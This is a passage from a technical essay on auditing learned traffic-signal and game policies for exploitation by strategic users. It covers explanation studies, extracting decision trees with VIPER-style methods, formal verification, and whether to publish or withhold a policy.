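Every step of the audit except the search and the simulation relies on an engineer noticing something. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this kind of noticing with image classifiers. They trained some classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that didn't already have the associated label. If the classifier then gave that label to more than 85% of the images, they counted it as faulty. Anyone able to add the cue to an image could therefore usually get the associated label, so the cue closely resembles an exploitable pattern.

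In one study, 200 people rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation: a saliency map, a score for how much the classifier relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced it. Others saw only the classifier's predictions. Half the design also varied whether participants were told about possible irrelevant cues.

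No explanation helped the people who hadn't been told about the cue. Among those who had, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible. A separate comparison by computer suggests this was because the explanations of faulty and sound classifiers were too similar to tell apart reliably on images without the cue. Saliency maps could also make a sound classifier appear to rely on the cue when it didn't.

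In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues after all. This disagreement matters for automated checks, but a score that separates faulty models from sound ones would not by itself show that people notice the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking for a cue to compute the explanation on inputs that contain it, and this advice applies to the audit too. An engineer who studies a traffic signal's saliency maps only when the reports are honest is like the people who weren't told about the cue. The maps may look the same whether or not the signal checks the reports it receives.

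Studies of control policies have mostly tested easier things than whether explanations help people find exploits. StateMask showed 41 people videos with the decisive moments marked by different methods, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of these people, 71% chose StateMask for a strong agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one. Matching intuition is a poor test of whether an explanation reveals exploits, because an accurate explanation of an unexpected weakness may well seem wrong. Guo and colleagues report that EDGE helped people identify good policies and work out why an agent had failed, which is closer to what an auditor does. In xSRL's study, participants had already watched the attack succeed. ORCAID left human evaluation for later and had six language models judge how readable the rules were.

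Fraud detection offers a more realistic setting, since fraudsters have something to gain. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment with the company Feedzai in which professional analysts judged real past transactions whose correct answers were known from records. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, who also worked with Feedzai, argue that design flaws in earlier realistic studies generally made explanations look more useful than they are. Even a well-designed study of this kind would measure whether analysts catch fraudulent transactions, not whether someone can find a way to fool the model.

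None of these studies asked people to find a way to profit from a policy. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same simulator and a signal with a planted weakness, but give only one group the explanation. If 30% of engineers would find the weakness unaided and 60% with the explanation, a study with about 42 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both groups should also examine a signal without the weakness, to measure how often the explanation leads to a false alarm.

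### What the audit can miss

A pattern can be spread over many steps, each too small to attract attention. Suppose a signal lengthens A's green by half a second after every cycle in which A reports the longer queue. An engineer could reasonably dismiss the half second gained from one false report, but twenty in a row add ten seconds to every later green. A method that ranks moments one at a time would rank each of these reports low. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with StateMask, which may overlook important states whose effects cancel out. If randomising one change of the lights adds 40 seconds of delay and randomising another removes 40, a mask that randomises both leaves the total delay unchanged, so neither change looks important.

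A search for changes that benefit one user may also miss strategies that require a group. Suppose the city lets each radio report at most two cars. With three cars on A and five on B, one false report raises A's count only to four, so a driver acting alone gains nothing. If all three drivers on A claim to be two cars, A's count is six and each saves 30 seconds. An engineer can repeat the search for small groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Thirty drivers can form 4,525 different groups of one to three. Restricting the search to drivers who could plausibly cooperate, such as those who work for the same firm, would make it more manageable.

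Finally, an explanation may leave out the input that matters. To keep its rules short, ORCAID drops a feature when this barely increases the average error. Suppose a signal gives immediate priority to any vehicle that identifies itself as an ambulance, and one in every 1,000 decisions involves such a vehicle. If the action is 0 for A and 1 for B, a rule that ignores ambulances and errs only in those decisions has a mean squared error of 0.001. The shorter rule would look excellent, but any driver able to imitate an ambulance's message could get a green light at will. Elashkin and Grumberg similarly note that STACHE's results depend on the factors the user chooses to describe a state. The engineer should therefore take the list of inputs in the first step from the controller's technical specification, and use the explanation only to decide which of them to examine first.

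## Whether policies readable by design are harder to exploit

An audit can miss an exploit when the explanation leaves out the input that the exploit depends on. A city could remove that risk by using a readable rule to control its traffic lights. The rule would then describe the controller perfectly in every situation, including those that strategic drivers create. If the rule is small enough, an engineer can also check every possible input instead of a sample.

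The rule "the longer reported queue goes first" is as readable as a rule can be, yet one car can exploit it. Readability helps only if the owner uses it to find and remove weaknesses. It also has drawbacks, since a policy small enough to read may make cruder decisions and be easier for drivers to predict.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of tests such as "are more than three cars waiting on A?", in which each answer leads to another test or to an action. Good trees are hard to train directly by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore start from a trained network and its reward estimates Q(s, a). Their method, VIPER, uses the same rounds as DAgger: the latest tree controls the system, and the network labels the states it reaches. VIPER adds two steps before fitting each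 new tree:

1. Give each state a weight that reflects how costly a mistake would be there.
2. Draw a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights.

The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the network's estimate of future reward from state s, and the minimum is over the available actions. If a traffic signal's two options have estimates of −10 and −11, the weight is 1. If they have estimates of −10 and −40, it is 30, so the tree trains on that state 30 times as often.

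Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an artificial task in which plain fidelity would favour a useless policy. That policy agrees with the original in every state it visits except one but receives no reward, while another policy disagrees almost everywhere and receives nearly the maximum.

The weighting also produces smaller trees. In a version of Pong that supplies positions and speeds instead of pixels, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions) to win every point, while DAgger's needed 7,967. A tree for the simulated running robot Half Cheetah had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network it imitated. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can trace a single decision through a tree of this kind but cannot work through the calculations themselves.

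The weighting is a drawback when drivers act strategically. It gives almost no weight to ties between approaches, so the tree's choice in a tie may be arbitrary, even though drivers care about it. An engineer who installs the tree can at least read how it handles ties.

### What the proofs found

Bastani and colleagues also trained a tree for a simpler Pong, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. The tree had only 31 nodes and played perfectly in trials. To find out whether it could ever miss, they wrote the tree and the ball's motion as linear inequalities and had a solver search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. They assumed that the ball moves at least one unit vertically per time-step on a screen 20 units high, so they only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns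 there within 40 steps.

The solver found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other mistakes in the network. The readable copy therefore introduced a fault that ordinary play did not reveal.

Either of two repairs was enough. One added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the faulty region, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. The solver then proved that the repaired controller never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

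For the larger Pong tree, they calculated how far all the measurements could shift before the action changed. This took less than three seconds for each of five states. A network-checking tool, run on a separately trained network, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The calculation allows every measurement to shift by the same amount, which fits noise better than strategic behavior, since a driver may be able to change one count by ten and the others not at all.

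A third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. A tree with three nodes kept the pole up, but the proof of this covers only ten time-steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a similar tree would bring the pole to rest upright, but found that neither the tree, despite its perfect score, nor the network it copied would do this. When they instead copied a controller designed for stability, the resulting tree brought the pole to rest upright if it started close to upright.

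### What a proof needs

Proving something about a policy's behavior requires a policy that a solver can handle, an exact statement of what should never happen, and a model of everything outside the policy. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their decision tree for Atari Pong always wins, because they had no model of how the game moves. For a policy used at a road junction, that model would have to include how drivers behave.

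*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) describes queries in which a solver searches for any state within given limits where the policy takes a forbidden action. The researchers timed these checks on 500 random queries per task, and they call choosing queries that cover every risk an open problem. An audit for exploitable patterns can help with that choice, because each suspected exploit becomes a query.

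Other checks run while the policy is in use. The trees in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) output several future actions at once, and an engineer can use a formula for the system's motion to see where these lead. In one example, a tree predicted crashes about seven time-steps ahead. Checking a traffic signal this way would require a formula for what drivers do next, which would stop being accurate once they changed their behaviour.

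### Proving a property of the traffic rule

For the signal that gives green to the longer reported queue, with ties going to B, a city might want this guarantee:

*If the true queues differ by more than one car and every other car reports honestly, no single car's report can change which approach gets the green.*

The false report of four cars, when A has three cars and B has five, is a counterexample. The problem is also widespread. Suppose each queue has at most ten cars and a driver can claim to be up to ten. A has at least one car and trails by two or more in 36 states, and in 35 of them one driver on A can take the green by making a false report. The exception is one car against ten, where the driver can only tie.

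A natural repair is to count each verified car once. A driver can then only report one car or stay silent, and silence lowers the count on the driver's own approach by one. If A leads by at least two cars, it still leads when one of its drivers stays silent, and silence from a driver on B widens the gap. The same is true when B leads, so the guarantee holds for queues of any length. No driver can get a green light by misreporting, because silence never helps the driver's own approach.

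This proof assumes that each driver has one certificate. If A has three cars and B has five, a driver on A with four certificates can again raise A's count to 2 + 4 = 6 and beat B. If A has five cars and B has three, a driver on B needs only three certificates, because they raise B's count to 2 + 3 = 5 and B wins ties. If drivers may hold up to k certificates, where k is at least two, the guarantee holds only when the true queues differ by at least k cars.

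It also assumes that the system verifies where each car is. If there are five cars on A and three on B, one car on A could claim to be on B. The count would then be four each, and B would get the green. A self-interested driver on A would not do this, but a saboteur might. The engineer can verify locations as well, or prove the weaker claim that no driver gains from a false report.

Even with both assumptions, the proof covers only one driver's report at one decision. Drivers who bunch together can still get an earlier green light without breaking the guarantee, because their queue really is longer. A proof about whole trips would need a model of how traffic moves and how drivers react to the lights.

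### MAVIPER's test against a new opponent

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, tested trees against opponents trained specifically to beat them. In their physical-deception game, two defenders protect two targets from one adversary, and only the defenders know which target is real. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at the same moment, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the real one. Both sides can succeed in the same game, which lasts 25 time-steps.

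Milani and colleagues copied trained networks into decision trees in several ways. IVIPER applies VIPER to each agent separately. MAVIPER grows a team's trees together, one level at a time, and discards training examples that too few of those trees would get right. Plain imitation fits a tree to the networks' recorded behavior without giving more weight to serious mistakes.

To measure exploitability, the researchers froze one side's trees and trained a new neural network for the other side until it stopped improving. They then compared the network's performance with that of the policy it replaced. They did this for trees with maximum depths of two, four and six tests.

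MAVIPER's defenders were the least exploitable at all three tree depths, while plain imitation did poorly. Plain imitation did well for the adversary, ahead of IVIPER and MAVIPER, which were about equal. Milani and colleagues suggest that a tree with only four levels can copy a nearly optimal adversary. Coordination matters only for the defenders, and with a single agent MAVIPER reduces to IVIPER.

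These results compare trees with other trees, not with the original networks. Measuring exploitability as an increase over a baseline can also make a weaker team look less exploitable even though it loses more often. If an adversary already succeeds in 80% of games against weak defenders, a new adversary can raise that rate by at most 20 percentage points, whereas against better defenders it might raise the rate from 40% to 70%.

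A separate experiment did include the networks, but with fixed opponents. The table shows how each kind of defender performed against a network adversary. The trees had a depth of four. "Fitted Q-iteration" trees learn to estimate future reward instead of copying the network's actions.

| Defenders | Adversary reached the real target | Defenders covered both targets |
|---|---|---|
| MAVIPER trees | 71% | 76% |
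| IVIPER trees | 77% | 32% |
| Plain imitation trees | 77% | 26% |
| Fitted Q-iteration trees | 58% | 0% |
| Original networks | 62% | 90% |

An adversary that guesses would pick the real target about half the time. The network adversary did better than that against every kind of defender. It also did better against the MAVIPER trees than against the networks, so the trees may have revealed more about which target was real. Milani and colleagues saw a likely reason in the IVIPER trees, where both defenders relied mostly on the real target's position. But the network defenders had probably trained alongside this adversary, which would also have helped them against it.

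### HYDRAVIPER on traffic signals

MAVIPER is slow to train, and it performed poorly on traffic signals in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method, HYDRAVIPER, weights each state by the average harm a mistake there would do to a whole group of signals, then fits each signal's tree separately. It also uses more of its simulation time on later trees and on those that look most promising.

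They tested it on simulated rush-hour traffic at three junctions in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt. The original networks came from MPLight, the same kind of controller that Xie and colleagues copied into scoring rules. Each tree had at most four levels of tests.

| Controller | Queue length, Cologne | Queue length, Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 18.9 | 23.0 |
| IVIPER trees | 22.1 | 21.5 |
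| MAVIPER trees | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| HYDRAVIPER trees | 16.7 | 19.8 |

The improvement over the networks is clear in Ingolstadt, but in Cologne the margins of error overlap. A readable policy therefore does not have to make ordinary traffic worse. HYDRAVIPER also took under four hours to train for Cologne, compared with more than nine for the other two tree methods. The shorter training time would help a city that has to refit its trees after finding an exploit.

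Chen and colleagues did not test strategic drivers, so their results do not show whether the trees are harder to exploit than the networks. They also acknowledge that they have not tested whether the trees help people understand the policies.

From one of their published trees, a driver could learn that the controller first tests whether more than 1.5 cars are waiting to turn left from the westbound side street. A low count leads mainly to phases for the main road, and a high count favours the side street. If the counts came from radio reports and one car was waiting, reporting one invented car would move the decision to the other half of the tree. Whether the light changed would depend on the tests further down the tree, which the driver could also read.

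Saleh and colleagues attacked a learned signal in Cologne with false reports. Running the same attack on a HYDRAVIPER tree and on the network it was trained to imitate would be a useful first comparison.

### Why a small tree may be easier to exploit

A small tree can be unable to follow even a simple rule exactly. Suppose a tree tests one count at a time, and queues A and B each have zero to ten cars. The tree needs at least 21 leaves (the end points that give an action) to follow the rule "the longer queue goes first", with ties going to B. A leaf that covers both the 3–3 and 4–4 ties also covers the state with four cars on A and three on B, where A should go first. Each of the 11 ties therefore needs its own leaf, and a similar argument shows that each of the ten states in which A leads by one does too. A tree with four levels of tests has at most 16 leaves, so it must get some states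 wrong. If the designer supplies the difference between the queues as an input, one test is enough.

Under a coarse rule, a smaller lie can also be enough to change who goes first. Suppose a decision tree simplifies the rule to "A goes first if it has more than three cars". With three cars on A and nine on B, a driver on A can get A to go first by claiming to be two cars. Under the exact rule, the driver would have to claim to be eight.

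VIPER's trees also always take the same action in a given state, which is a weakness in games where players need to be unpredictable. Anthony and colleagues point out that an exact best response in Diplomacy would be deterministic and highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can predict every move wins every round. A readable policy can still be random, though. Choosing each move with probability one third is a one-line rule that nobody can exploit, and some randomised policies are safe to publish for this reason.

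In poker, a policy can be exploitable even when its individual decisions are accurate. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (2016) describes decision trees trained on solutions to 64,000 simplified poker games. Trees that predicted the strategy for each hand separately had the lowest error, but according to the paper, predicting all the hands together would almost certainly produce a less exploitable strategy, because the bets have to be balanced across hands. A player who bets one amount with weak hands and another with strong ones reveals which kind of hand they hold.

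Readable policies may be easy to predict even when their owners keep them secret. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had language models reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs by watching them play and designing opponents to test them. The best of the twelve models closed 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the target, and the weakest closed 34%. In a follow-up experiment, challengers that saw the reconstructed code won more often than those that were given only the rules, and challengers that saw the real code did better still.

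None of the hidden programs was a neural network, and none changed in response to its opponents, so the experiment does not show that readable policies are easier to reconstruct than other kinds. The neural network that Saleh and colleagues attacked could also be copied closely.

### Comparing readable policies with networks

The largest reported advantage for readable policies comes from Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*. They repeatedly asked a language model to write a program that beats a mixture of earlier programs and compared the result with neural networks trained in a similar loop. They measured exploitability as a policy's average loss to the most damaging opponent in a fixed set.

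In rock-paper-scissors, with 43 hand-written opponents, the least exploitable version of the programs lost 25.2 points over 1,000 rounds, compared with 423.2 for the networks. In 100 hands of Leduc poker, with three opponents, the losses were 4.4 and 58.4. But in rock-paper-scissors, programs written without information about opponents lost 614.2, more than the networks. Being readable was not enough, and preparation against opponents seems to have mattered more.

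These programs are also more complex than a small tree. The final policy is a random mixture of programs, and the best single program for rock-paper-scissors combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move. Hennes and colleagues did not train a new opponent against each finished policy, so either kind of policy could have weaknesses that the fixed opponents did not expose.

Full-scale poker provides a closer comparison of model types. According to *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023), Bertsimas and Paskov trained a neural network, a large collection of decision trees and a single readable tree to copy the same strategy. The network played best, followed closely by the collection, and the single tree was not far behind. The three models played each other and an existing poker program, so the ranking measures playing strength, not exploitability.

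No published study appears to have trained new opponents against both a decision tree and the network it copied under the same conditions. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have proved that a readable policy withstands opponents who keep adapting to it. The existing proofs cover fixed rules of motion, and the tests with trained opponents give only lower bounds on how exploitable a policy is.

For a small tree and a single decision, an engineer can calculate a driver's largest possible gain exactly, but for a large network a search may find only part of it. If the calculation gives 30 seconds for the tree and the search finds 12 for the network, the network may still be more exploitable. For a fair comparison, the engineer should run the same search on both, with the same limits on drivers and the same amount of practice, and report the exact figure for the tree separately. The engineer should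 also compare the delays under each policy when drivers behave honestly.

The comparison should also continue after a repair. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner, new opponents beat it in other ways. An engineer who adds one test to a small tree can see which states change and rerun the proof in seconds. The simulated drivers still have to practise against the repaired tree, because they may gain from behaviour that the proof's model of drivers omits.

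## Deciding how much of the explanation to give users

An engineer who has tested and repaired a policy must still decide who should see its explanation. Honest drivers could use the explanation to plan their trips or dispute an unfair wait, while others could use it to cheat. In some games, a policy's owner can publish all of it and lose nothing, so those games are a useful starting point.

### Policies that are safe to publish

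In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails on a coin at the same time. One player wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins a penny if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent knows this.

If the other player instead shows heads with probability p, a matcher who knows p will always show the more likely side and win an average of |2p − 1| of a penny per round. That is 0.2 of a penny when p is 0.6 and nothing when p is 0.5. A player who chooses each side with equal probability can therefore announce this strategy in advance, and need only keep each choice secret until both coins are on the table.

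The same reasoning extends to any two-player *zero-sum* game, meaning one in which each side's gain is the other's loss. A *minimax policy* makes the worst average result as good as possible:

v = max over π of min over β of U(π, β)

Here π is the policy, β is the opponent's behaviour and U is the policy owner's average result. The minimum already allows for an opponent who has read the policy, so publishing it cannot push the result below v. If the game is finite and both sides can randomise, a skilled opponent can limit the owner to v even without seeing the policy, so keeping it secret gains the owner nothing against such an opponent.

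Few services meet these conditions. For example, a city and its drivers are not opponents, and the drivers compete with one another. A trained policy may also be far from minimax.

Making the lights random also adds delay. With three cars on A, five on B and 30 seconds for each green, serving B first delays A's drivers by a total of 90 car-seconds, and serving A first delays B's drivers by 150. A coin toss averages 120 and false reports can't influence it, but when reports are honest, it adds 30 car-seconds of delay compared with serving the longer queue. Here, the coin toss reduces average delay only if false reports would otherwise reverse more than half the decisions.

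### The case for withholding

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, calculate what a designer loses by publishing an algorithm. In one of their examples, a committee judges job candidates by their recommendation letters. A professor knows a candidate's true quality X but wants the committee to believe it is X + Θ, where Θ is the professor's bias. The *price of transparency* is a ratio of two errors:

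PoT = J* / J**

J* is the committee's average squared error when professors know how it works and write their letters accordingly. J** is the error when they write truthfully, not knowing how it works.

Quality and bias both follow normal distributions in the model. The committee knows how much professors tend to exaggerate and discounts the letters, but some uncertainty remains. It then sorts the candidates into a fixed number of groups, which adds a rounding error. The price becomes

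PoT = (D_R + D_Q(σ̂²)) / D_Q(σ²)

where D_R is the error that remains after discounting, D_Q is the rounding error, σ² is the variance of true quality and σ̂² is the variance of the committee's estimates.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the bias is unrelated to quality, with a variance of 0.75. The formulas give D_R = 0.25 and σ̂² = 0.75. With four groups, the rounding error is about 0.118 times the variance, so the ratio of the committee's error to its error with truthful letters is (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.118) / 0.118, or about 2.9. With eight groups the ratio is about 8, because the error with truthful letters is much smaller. The calculation uses an approximation that works best with many groups.

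Exaggeration does no harm in this model if the committee can predict it exactly. If the bias depended only on the candidate's quality, the committee could undo it, so D_R would be zero and the price would be 1. The model has no explicit penalty for misreporting, and it assumes that secrecy makes everyone truthful.

Instead of hiding an explanation, an operator could train a policy that is hard to explain. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, do this by penalising an agent whenever a surrogate can predict it. After each episode, their program fits a small decision tree to some of the agent's moves and tests it on others. The final reward is

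R = [(1 − λ) R_task + λ(1 − 2A)] (H − T)

R_task is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and A is the share of test moves that the tree predicts correctly. H is the time limit, and T is the step at which the episode ends. The weight λ, from 0 to 1, sets how much being unpredictable matters.

With λ = 0.5 and a limit of 100 steps, an agent that succeeds at step 40 but is 90% predictable earns (0.5 − 0.4) × 60 = 6. An agent that succeeds at step 50 but is only 40% predictable earns (0.5 + 0.1) × 50 = 30. The reward therefore strongly favors taking a less obvious route.

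In the first of two tasks, an agent crosses a grid to a randomly placed goal while an observer drops obstacles in its way. The observer places them at random at first, then based on the agent's recent moves and most common directions. Of nine agents with different values of the weight λ, the one with λ = 0.8 had the most training episodes that were both successful and hard to predict. At λ = 1, success began to decline.

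In the second task, a minnow tries to reach the far wall of an arena without being caught by an equally fast shark. Setting λ to 0.5 gave the best balance. The minnow trained with this setting swam briefly towards the shark and then wove past it, whereas an ordinary minnow took a fairly direct route. The ordinary minnow was still easier to predict after the researchers added enough noise to make it equally random, so the λ = 0.5 minnow's unpredictability did not come from randomness alone.

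Neither opponent learned during these experiments. The shark always heads for the minnow's current position without predicting where it will go, so the minnow's success against it does not show that unpredictability offers protection. The trees were also small, with at most three levels of tests in the grid and seven in the arena. An opponent with hundreds of recorded episodes could fit a much larger model. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave adaptive opponents to future work.

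At a junction, this kind of training would also make the signal harder for the city's own engineers to check. It might do little to stop false reports, because drivers can benefit from them without predicting the lights. The colluding cars in Monaco learned without seeing the policy, and always claiming to be ten vehicles worked almost as well as what they learned.

### The case for publishing

Publishing a rule can also encourage users to do something useful. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model a firm that pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented applicants. The firm cannot observe talent, so it relies on two features. Education is a *causal* feature because it makes any worker more productive. The other feature is *correlational* because it is more common among talented applicants but does not affect their work. Wearing glasses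 is one of the paper's examples. Anyone who knows the firm uses this second feature can easily fake it.

While the rule is secret, talented applicants have less reason to study because the correlational feature can get them hired. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone fakes the feature, so it no longer helps the firm identify talent. Applicants can then stand out only through education, which is easier for talented applicants than for others.

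Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are talented and the wage is 1. A talented worker produces 1.6, others produce nothing, and education adds 0.5 to anyone's output. The correlational feature occurs in 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others. The model's formulas give the results below. The applicants' total is their wages minus what they spend on education.

| Cost of education for talented applicants and for others | Firm's profit, secret rule | Firm's profit, published rule | Applicants' total, secret rule | Applicants' total, published rule |
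|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.2 | 14 | 55 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 14 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | 14 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 1.2 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 39 | 30 | 42.5 | 92.5 |

In the first row, nobody studies while the rule is secret, and the firm hires 40 talented applicants and 10 others. After publication, only the talented applicants study, and the firm hires all 50. Its profit rises, but the applicants earn the same wages as before and now pay for their education. In the third row, education costs more than the wage, so nobody studies. The firm can no longer tell applicants apart, and it hires nobody because the average worker would produce less than the wage. In the last row, everyone studies anyway, and publication leads the firm to hire them all.

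A more accurate hidden feature can strengthen the case for publishing the rule. Suppose education costs talented applicants 0.15 and others 1.2. If 80% of talented applicants have the feature, studying raises their chance of a job from 80% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.2, so they study even when the rule is secret. If 90% of talented applicants and 10% of the others have the feature, studying is worth only 0.1 to talented applicants, less than it costs them, so they don't study when the rule is secret. Publishing the rule then raises the firm's profit from 22 to 55.

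These gains depend on what applicants do under secrecy. In the first row, it would also be stable for all the talented applicants to study from the start, in which case publication would change nothing. Wang and colleagues assume that applicants settle on whichever outcome is better for them.

They also report that both the firm and the applicants gain from publication over a range of moderate costs, but this result looks doubtful. It starts from a secret rule under which some talented applicants study and no others do, so the firm hires everyone who has studied. Suppose education costs the others 0.5. If one of them studied, they would be certain of a job and come out 0.5 ahead. If they didn't, they would have at most a 20% chance of a job, worth 0.2. The others would therefore study too, and it would no longer be true that only talented applicants study. By the model's own formulas, applicants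 as a whole gain from publication in exactly the cases where the others have this incentive to study.

The distinction between the two kinds of feature is still useful for a traffic signal. A reported car count is like the correlational feature, since drivers can inflate it without improving the traffic. If the signal instead favours vehicles that carry more people, and the city can verify the number, drivers could gain by sharing cars, which would shorten the queues for everyone. Publishing a rule is much less risky for a city when the easiest way to benefit from the rule is to do something the city wants.

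### Explanations that leave honest users worse off

Partial disclosure creates a different risk. An honest user may act on an explanation and end up worse off. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with car insurance. A customer with features x₀ receives a quote g(x₀) and can change those features at a cost, for example by installing a tracking device. If the explanation is a surrogate f, the customer chooses the change that looks best according to f but pays the premium set by g.

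Suppose the surrogate suggests that a device costing £150 would cut the premium by £200. If the real cut is £100, the customer loses £50. To rule out such losses for every possible cost, the surrogate must satisfy

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every change x that really lowers the premium. In other words, the surrogate must never overstate a saving. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't cover changes that leave the premium the same or raise it. A surrogate could satisfy it and still promise a saving from a change that has no effect.

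To test common explanations, Vo and colleagues simulated 100 users with one feature each and the scoring rule g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1, where lower scores are better. Changing the feature carried a penalty that grew with the square of the change. When users were given a curve fitted to the rule near their starting point, 49% made a change that left them worse off. With LIME's straight-line explanations, 95% did.

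For example, at x = 1 the score falls at a rate of 2 per unit as a user moves down. If a move of size d costs 0.5d², a straight-line explanation makes a two-unit move look best, because it appears to lower the score by 4 at a cost of 2. But the move takes the user to x = −1, where the true score is the same as at x = 1, so the user bears the cost without any benefit.

Vo and colleagues recommend giving users a specific change and the score it would produce, so that they can compare the true saving with their own cost. In the experiment, no user was worse off, even when the program picked recommendations at random. This result follows from the assumption that users either accept the recommendation or change nothing, so it is not evidence of how real people would respond.

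Avoiding harm is also a low standard, because an operator could meet it by recommending a change that saves £100 and costs £99 while leaving out one that saves £80 and costs £10. The operator may also have its own reasons for choosing a recommendation. When Vo and colleagues trained the recommendations together with the scoring model, the model's prediction error on simulated insurance data was 0.0002, compared with 0.007 to 0.01 for three fixed ways of choosing recommendations. The recommendations moved users to feature values where the model was accurate, which are not necessarily the values that suit users best.

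At a junction, a program that looks for the helpful change that takes the least effort could easily recommend a false report, so the city would have to limit the advice to real changes, such as leaving ten minutes later.

### When users come back every day

These models all describe a single encounter. Akyol and colleagues assume that users are truthful when the rule is secret, Wang and colleagues assume that nobody discovers the hidden feature, and Vo and colleagues leave out what users learn from experience. But drivers who pass the same junction every day see how the lights respond.

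Secrecy may therefore only delay the loss. Suppose drivers need D days to discover a trick, the city replaces the policy after N days, and the trick causes the same loss every day it is used. Secrecy then avoids a share D/N of the loss that publication would cause. If drivers need one year and the city replaces the policy after two, secrecy avoids half the loss. If drivers guess on the first day that the lights favour longer queues, it avoids almost none. Replacing the policy helps only if the old trick doesn't work on the new one.

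The price of transparency shrinks for the same reason. In the four-group example, publishing the rule makes the error 2.9 times as large. But if users discover the secret rule halfway through the period, the average error under secrecy is (1 + 2.9) / 2 = 1.95 times the truthful level. Publishing then makes the error over the whole period 2.9 / 1.95, or about 1.5, times as large as secrecy does.

Secrecy also favours users who can experiment most. Suppose it takes 3,000 trips to learn a trick. A delivery firm with 30 vans, each making ten trips a day, would learn it in ten days, but a commuter making two trips a day would need about four years. Publishing the rule would remove this advantage, though it would give the trick to everyone at once.

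The benefits of publication also depend on whether the policy can change over time. In the hiring model, the firm stops relying on the correlational feature once everyone fakes it. A traffic signal with a fixed policy would keep acting on the false reports, so a city that publishes its rule should be ready to change the policy when drivers respond.

None of these papers compares a published explanation with a secret one over many rounds. An engineer could do this by simulating two groups of drivers, only one of which starts with the explanation, and comparing how much time each group saves after 10, 100 and 1,000 trips. If the group without the explanation catches up after 100 trips, secrecy protects the signal for about that long. The test should also include honest drivers, to measure how much time the explanation saves them.

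### Comparing the options

An operator can choose between several kinds of disclosure, or give different people different ones.

| What the operator discloses | Honest driver | Driver who wants to cheat | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full policy, to everyone | Can predict the lights and check any decision, if the policy is readable | Can work out the smallest false report that succeeds | Can test any input and compare notes with outside experts |
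| Reasons for one decision | Learns the cause of a wait and can dispute a wrong count | Gets one example of the rule and can pool it with others | Can look for conflicting reasons, but only among decisions that occurred |
| Advice on what to change | Learns of one change that may be worth making | Learns little, unless the advice includes changes to a report | Has to check that the advice is accurate and that better advice was available to the user |
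| The full policy, to auditors only | Has to trust the auditor | Has to experiment or obtain a leak | Can test any input, but without help from the public |

Reasons for single decisions can reveal more than the operator intends. For example, "B went first because it reported five cars and A reported three" reveals most of the rule. Giving the reason after the trip hides the current queues from a driver who is about to lie, but the driver can still learn the rule. The reasons may also be false, so the operator needs an audit whatever it chooses to tell drivers.

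If a traffic signal relies on radio reports from cars, disclosing the rule to auditors first is safest, because the weakness is easy to exploit and the city can still fix it. In the meantime, the city could explain the signal's decisions to drivers afterward and advise them on real changes they could make. Publishing the rule is much less risky after the city starts checking locations and counting each verified car only once, though the city should first test whether drivers could use the rule to time their arrival.

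Even when the auditor is competent, keeping a traffic signal's policy from the public may prevent outsiders from finding and reporting a fault. Players of KataGo, for example, shared diagrams of its weakness. An operator that withholds the policy should at least publish what the auditor tested and how much simulated drivers gained.

### The legal duty to explain in the European Union

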